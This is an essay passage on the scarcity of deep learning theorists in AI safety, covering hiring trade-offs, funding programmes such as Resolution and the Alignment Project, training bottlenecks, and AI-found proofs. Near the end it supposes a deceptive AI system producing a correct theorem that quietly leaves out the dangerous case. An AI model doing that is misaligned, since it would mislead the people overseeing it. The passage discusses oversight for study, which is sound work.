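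### Who would have taken the job

Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, has argued that a unique post in government or a non-profit matters more than another senior post at a company. By his reasoning, a theorist may be more productive at a company and still do more good elsewhere, if the company could easily have hired someone nearly as good and her old employer could not.

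Suppose she would produce 10 units of useful research a year at the company and 6 at her small non-profit. If she stays, the company hires another candidate who produces 8. If she leaves, the non-profit finds only a beginner who produces 1. The effect of her move is

$$(10-8) - (6-1) = -3$$

She is doing much more than before, but the world has 3 units less research each year.

The answer changes if the other candidate for the company job also works at a small non-profit, because he can stay there if the theorist takes the job.

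| | If she moves | If she stays |
|---|---|---|
| Company post | 10 | 8 |
| Her non-profit post | 1 | 6 |
| His non-profit post | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 15 |

In this case her move adds 2 units, because the company would have taken one person from the non-profits anyway. Research benefits more if that person is the one who will make more use of the post. Irving's argument is therefore strongest when companies can recruit from outside AI safety, as they increasingly can now that they hire physicists and pure mathematicians.

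For the same reason, Tsimerman's move probably did little harm to AI safety. He worked mainly on geometry and number theory until he shifted his focus because he was worried about AI, and his move did not leave a safety organisation short of staff. Toronto's students lose a supervisor, and outside governments lose a possible adviser. But if he would realistically have written only an occasional paper on AI risk from a mathematics department, OpenAI's offer may have brought a theorist into the field full time.

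Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon with another capabilities researcher, so his resignation will hardly slow the company down. Any good it did came from his warning, which more than 100 million people saw. A theorist who resigned quietly from a safety team could not expect such an audience, so the case for her leaving would depend on what she did next.

A senior member of one of the small theory groups would usually contribute more to long-term safety research by staying, because she would be so hard to replace. Moving would be better only if a company safety team let her continue the theory and publish it, and if the team could do much more with her than with its second choice. Some teams might meet these conditions. She could learn more about her prospects by asking what the last few theorists the team hired are working on now and what they have published since joining.

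## Can funding, training or AI systems relieve the shortage?

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) founded Resolution, a non-profit that gives theorists who want more colleagues and better pay an alternative to the AI companies. The founders hope to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, compared with 14 at Timaeus, ARC and Simplex combined in the 2025 tally. Irving left UK AISI to become Resolution's chief scientist. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders are relying on a very large grant and on AI systems that can do part of the research. They don't plan to train beginners, so other organisations will have to do that.

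### Money for theorists

Until recently, funders spent little on this kind of research. In a 2022 round, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the foundation, the largest charitable funder in the area, spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

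Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised Resolution up to $160 million in July 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

| Programme | Start | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning | September 2025 | Up to $8 million over four years | 17 principal investigators |
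| Alignment Project | First grants February 2026 | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 projects |
| Resolution | Grant July 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | One organisation |

The Alignment Project reached the widest range of researchers. UK AISI launched it in 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 applications, and the project funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

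Some of these projects are clearly deep learning theory. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Ordinary methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. If the new method works on large networks, engineers could switch to it, and theorists could predict the outcome of training without having to explain the methods used now. Also at Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Other grants went to mathematical work on different subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including the question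 of what a system should remember or forget.

The Alignment Project also published lists of open problems, which may help outsiders as much as the grants do. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether a few large-scale variables can predict how a training run will end, whether learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty, and whether there is a limit to how quickly a model forgets its safety training during further training. It separates questions already studied from those on which UK AISI knows of no earlier work. A physicist new to AI safety can look through the list for a problem that resembles a familiar one.

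Proposals came from 466 institutions, which is some of the best evidence that academics are willing to do alignment research. The call covered much more than theory, though, and researchers often adapt their interests to the money available. Some of the applications may have been poor. But 41 groups passed the first assessment and then received nothing. Funding them at the average rate would have cost about £18 million, or roughly $25 million, which is less than a sixth of the Resolution grant.

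UK AISI announced in February that applications for another funding round would open in the summer. *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI promises other academic grants. Such irregular grants can pay for a project, but researchers can't rely on them to plan ten years of work on a theory.

The Simons collaboration lasts longer, but it is small. The Simons Foundation gives it up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. Split evenly, that is less than $120,000 a year for each of the 17 investigators, including overheads, or about enough for one junior researcher. The collaboration's purpose is to understand how networks learn, and its announcement doesn't mention safety. Companies can also undo part of a grant's effect by hiring the researchers it supports. Barkeshli, one of the 17, left for Anthropic in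 July, ten months after the collaboration began.

Funders also tend to choose the same people. Ganguli directs the Simons collaboration, shares an Alignment Project grant with Silverstein and was among the recipients in 2022. Each grant may let him hire more students, but none of the grants brought a new senior theorist into the field.

The research is too recent to judge. The Alignment Project's grantees have had less than ten months since the announcement, and Resolution is six months old. Theory can take much longer, even when governments want it. Hoogland recounts in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that a parliamentary committee asked for long-term research after a fatal steam boiler explosion in 1817, and the science took at least another two decades.

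### Whom can Resolution hire?

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs, so the funder is treating people as a possible limit.

Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that a lack of talent held it back when it started funding AI safety more than a decade ago. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could found teams still makes it hard to spend the money available, and that its own recruitment may make this worse.

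If Resolution hires 30 theorists, 20 from other safety groups and 10 from universities, the field gains only 10 people, and some of the safety groups may struggle to continue. Resolution also covers several subjects, including game theory and debate between AI systems, so not all of its theorists will study how networks learn.

Bringing the same people together could still help. Resolution's founders point out that separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will have very few exchanges if superintelligence arrives in a few years. Over three years they would have six, while colleagues who met weekly would have about 150. Resolution also offers the critical mass of colleagues and the secure jobs that the researcher who wrote the 2023 post on a mathematical theory of interpretability lacked, but only to people who are already experienced.

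It also offers salaries well above the norms for universities and non-profits, but it does not try to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. That pay should be enough for someone who would accept a moderate loss of income to work on theory, but it won't keep many people who choose purely by pay.

Some people doubt that any amount of hiring would be enough. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, told Irving he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligent systems. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

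The money also depends partly on the AI companies. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), another $40 billion a year in philanthropy depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic also both support the Alignment Project. If the companies do well, donors will have more to spend on theorists, but so will the companies. A collapse in the companies' value may eliminate both the donations and the competing job offers.

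### Training more people

A small grant for training can have a large effect. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave its first $250,000 to a side project by some students that later became MATS. MATS now leads more AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences than any other organisation. Most of this work is not deep learning theory, which has a worse shortage of supervisors.

Suppose 20 people can supervise a theorist properly, and each takes on one newcomer every two years, so ten newcomers start each year. If training takes four years and half of the newcomers then stay in the subject, the number of supervisors will remain at 20 for four years and then rise by about five a year. Doubling the budget won't speed this up much if the supervisors have no more time.

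Resolution will not add many places for beginners, since it doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. They regret this because they think healthy sciences depend on contact between generations for new ideas. They are asking for suggestions, such as positions for younger researchers who have their own research agendas, and are talking to other organisations that plan to focus on training.

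Recruiting people who have already finished their mathematical training is much quicker. A professor of statistical physics might need a year to learn about AI safety, and could then supervise students. The Alignment Project is set up for people like this. It gives grantees an alignment expert to discuss their ideas with throughout the project, which universities often lack. Some members of the UK AISI team that provided this expertise have now moved to Resolution, so the two remedies need the same few people.

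Mathematicians who join AI safety may also choose to work on something other than the theory of deep learning. The founders of RESI, a new non-profit institute, come from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition, much as cryptographers did for secrecy. They also hope to prove which guarantees are impossible. Their work could be very useful, but it would bring more theorists into AI safety without adding many who study how networks learn.

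It is hard to say how many trainees stay in the field, because Timaeus, Simplex and ARC do not appear to publish figures on where their former staff and students work. Four people from Timaeus, including Hoogland and Murfet, are among Resolution's founders, and Resolution reports that ARC and Simplex are expanding. But these people were the most committed from the start. The best measure of a training programme would be the share of its students who still work on theory three years later.

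### Proofs from machines

In November 2026, AI systems made one of the scarce skills much easier to get. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

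Three days after the announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the three credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

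A theorist with access to such a model no longer has to be able to prove every hard theorem herself. How much faster this makes her depends on the rest of her work. If proofs take up a fraction $p$ of her time and AI makes them $k$ times faster, her overall speed rises by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If a theorist spends 40% of her time on proofs ($p = 0.4$) and AI makes that work 10 times as fast ($k = 10$), she works about 1.56 times as fast overall, so 30 theorists can do the work of 47. Even if proofs took no time, 30 theorists could only do the work of 50, because the other 60% of their time goes on choosing questions, finding definitions, running experiments and understanding the answers. AI can also speed up experiments, but judgement would then make up an even larger share of the remaining work.

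AI may reduce both the patience and the mathematical skill that theory requires. A model that finds a counterexample in a few days can save a theorist months of trying to prove a false statement. Some patient people who lack the mathematical skill could also do theory now, if they know enough mathematics to tell whether a theorem answers their question.

More mathematicians could also start looking for a new subject. Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel the proof as an end, and in his case as the loss of "a principal guiding light" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Mathematicians may be easier to interest in how AI systems work when such a system has just solved their favourite problem.

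However, a proof does not always bring understanding. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, concludes that we now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. This may not last, since someone shortened the proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days, to 76,000 lines. The shorter version appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

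A bigger difference for AI safety is that mathematicians had known the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, while nobody has an equally clear definition of honesty for a trained network. A theorem that some training method makes deception unlikely would need a definition of deception, a description of the data and assumptions about the network. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from these, but not that they describe a real chatbot. Somebody would still have to read the statement closely and compare it with experiments.

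### Choosing what to prove

AI systems already do well at safety research when they can measure success. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent with a measurable goal can try something, see whether the score improves and try again.

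There is usually no such score for choosing a research project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best AI model picked the same proposal as experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%.

With so few pairs, 60% is not a strong result. It means about 55 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. It was also the best score among several models, so luck could explain some of its lead over chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

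The differences are too small to show that models are getting worse at judging research, but there is no sign that they are getting better. GPT-6.2 Astra also supplied the main ideas for the network algorithm, so even exceptional mathematical ability doesn't seem to come with good judgement about safety research. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work, and it covers safety proposals in general rather than deep learning theory.

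Resolution accepts that today's models have much less of this judgement than the best human researchers. Its founders hope to use human judgement more efficiently, much as a successful professor directs a larger laboratory. They also think theory makes research easier to automate, because proofs and experiments catch different mistakes.

The benefit of having both checks can be large. Suppose an AI system proposes many ideas, of which 10% are good, and that each check passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. After one check, a third of the surviving ideas are good. After two independent checks, the share is

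$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^2}{0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.69$$

A small team could then have far fewer bad ideas to examine. The calculation assumes that the checks fail for different reasons. If the proof and the experiment use the same bad definition of deception, a bad idea can easily pass both. Resolution's founders worry about errors like this and are not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems are not trying to mislead anyone.

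### Will AI understand itself first?

If AI keeps improving, a student might reasonably ask why she should spend years learning a theory that AI could soon work out without her. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, so new work can matter soon. They also doubt that an AI system working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. They argue that anyone who cares about safety should want a theory that people can follow, because people will have to oversee AI systems unless they are willing to let the systems oversee themselves.

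They wrote this before the November proofs, which weaken the argument that people will stay closely involved. Khanna, Putterman and Song described their own intellectual intervention as minimal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach but says Claude far outpaced him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A student whose main strength is difficult proofs therefore has less reason to expect the field to need her in five years.

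The argument about oversight is stronger. A deceptive AI system could produce a correct theorem that leaves out the dangerous case. A person who can't understand the assumptions would have to trust the system or ask another AI system to check the theorem. To avoid this, people need to know enough theory to understand what the theorem covers, though they don't need to read every line of the proof. That requires fewer theorists than proving everything by hand, and they need to be good at definitions and sceptical of attractive results.

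Automation could also make these theorists more dependent on the companies, which use the strongest models first. Resolution expects some of the best models to stay out of general use for long periods. A company may refuse to share one with an outside group that lacks good security, and in some cases others may also decide who gets access.

Access to unreleased models would make company jobs more attractive to theorists. Suppose a theorist produces 6 units of research a year without AI, 12 with a public model and 18 with a company's unreleased model. Without AI, she is equally productive inside and outside the company, but with these models she produces 50% more by joining it. Even if the public gets the same model six months later, the company will probably have a better one by then.

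Researchers outside the AI companies can use GPT-6.2 Astra, which is publicly available. But research with such models takes a lot of paid computing, and Resolution expects to need at least ten times its original fundraising target of $100–150 million if its approach works. It will use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for much of its routine work. Its founders chose to stay outside the companies partly so that they could speak out loudly if they found that alignment was too hard, but they may have to do so while relying on those companies' tools.

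A group of four people can hardly afford the security that a company might demand, while a large organisation can spread the cost over many projects. Resolution would like to share its automated research tools with smaller groups but does not yet know how much sharing the security rules for the strongest models would allow.
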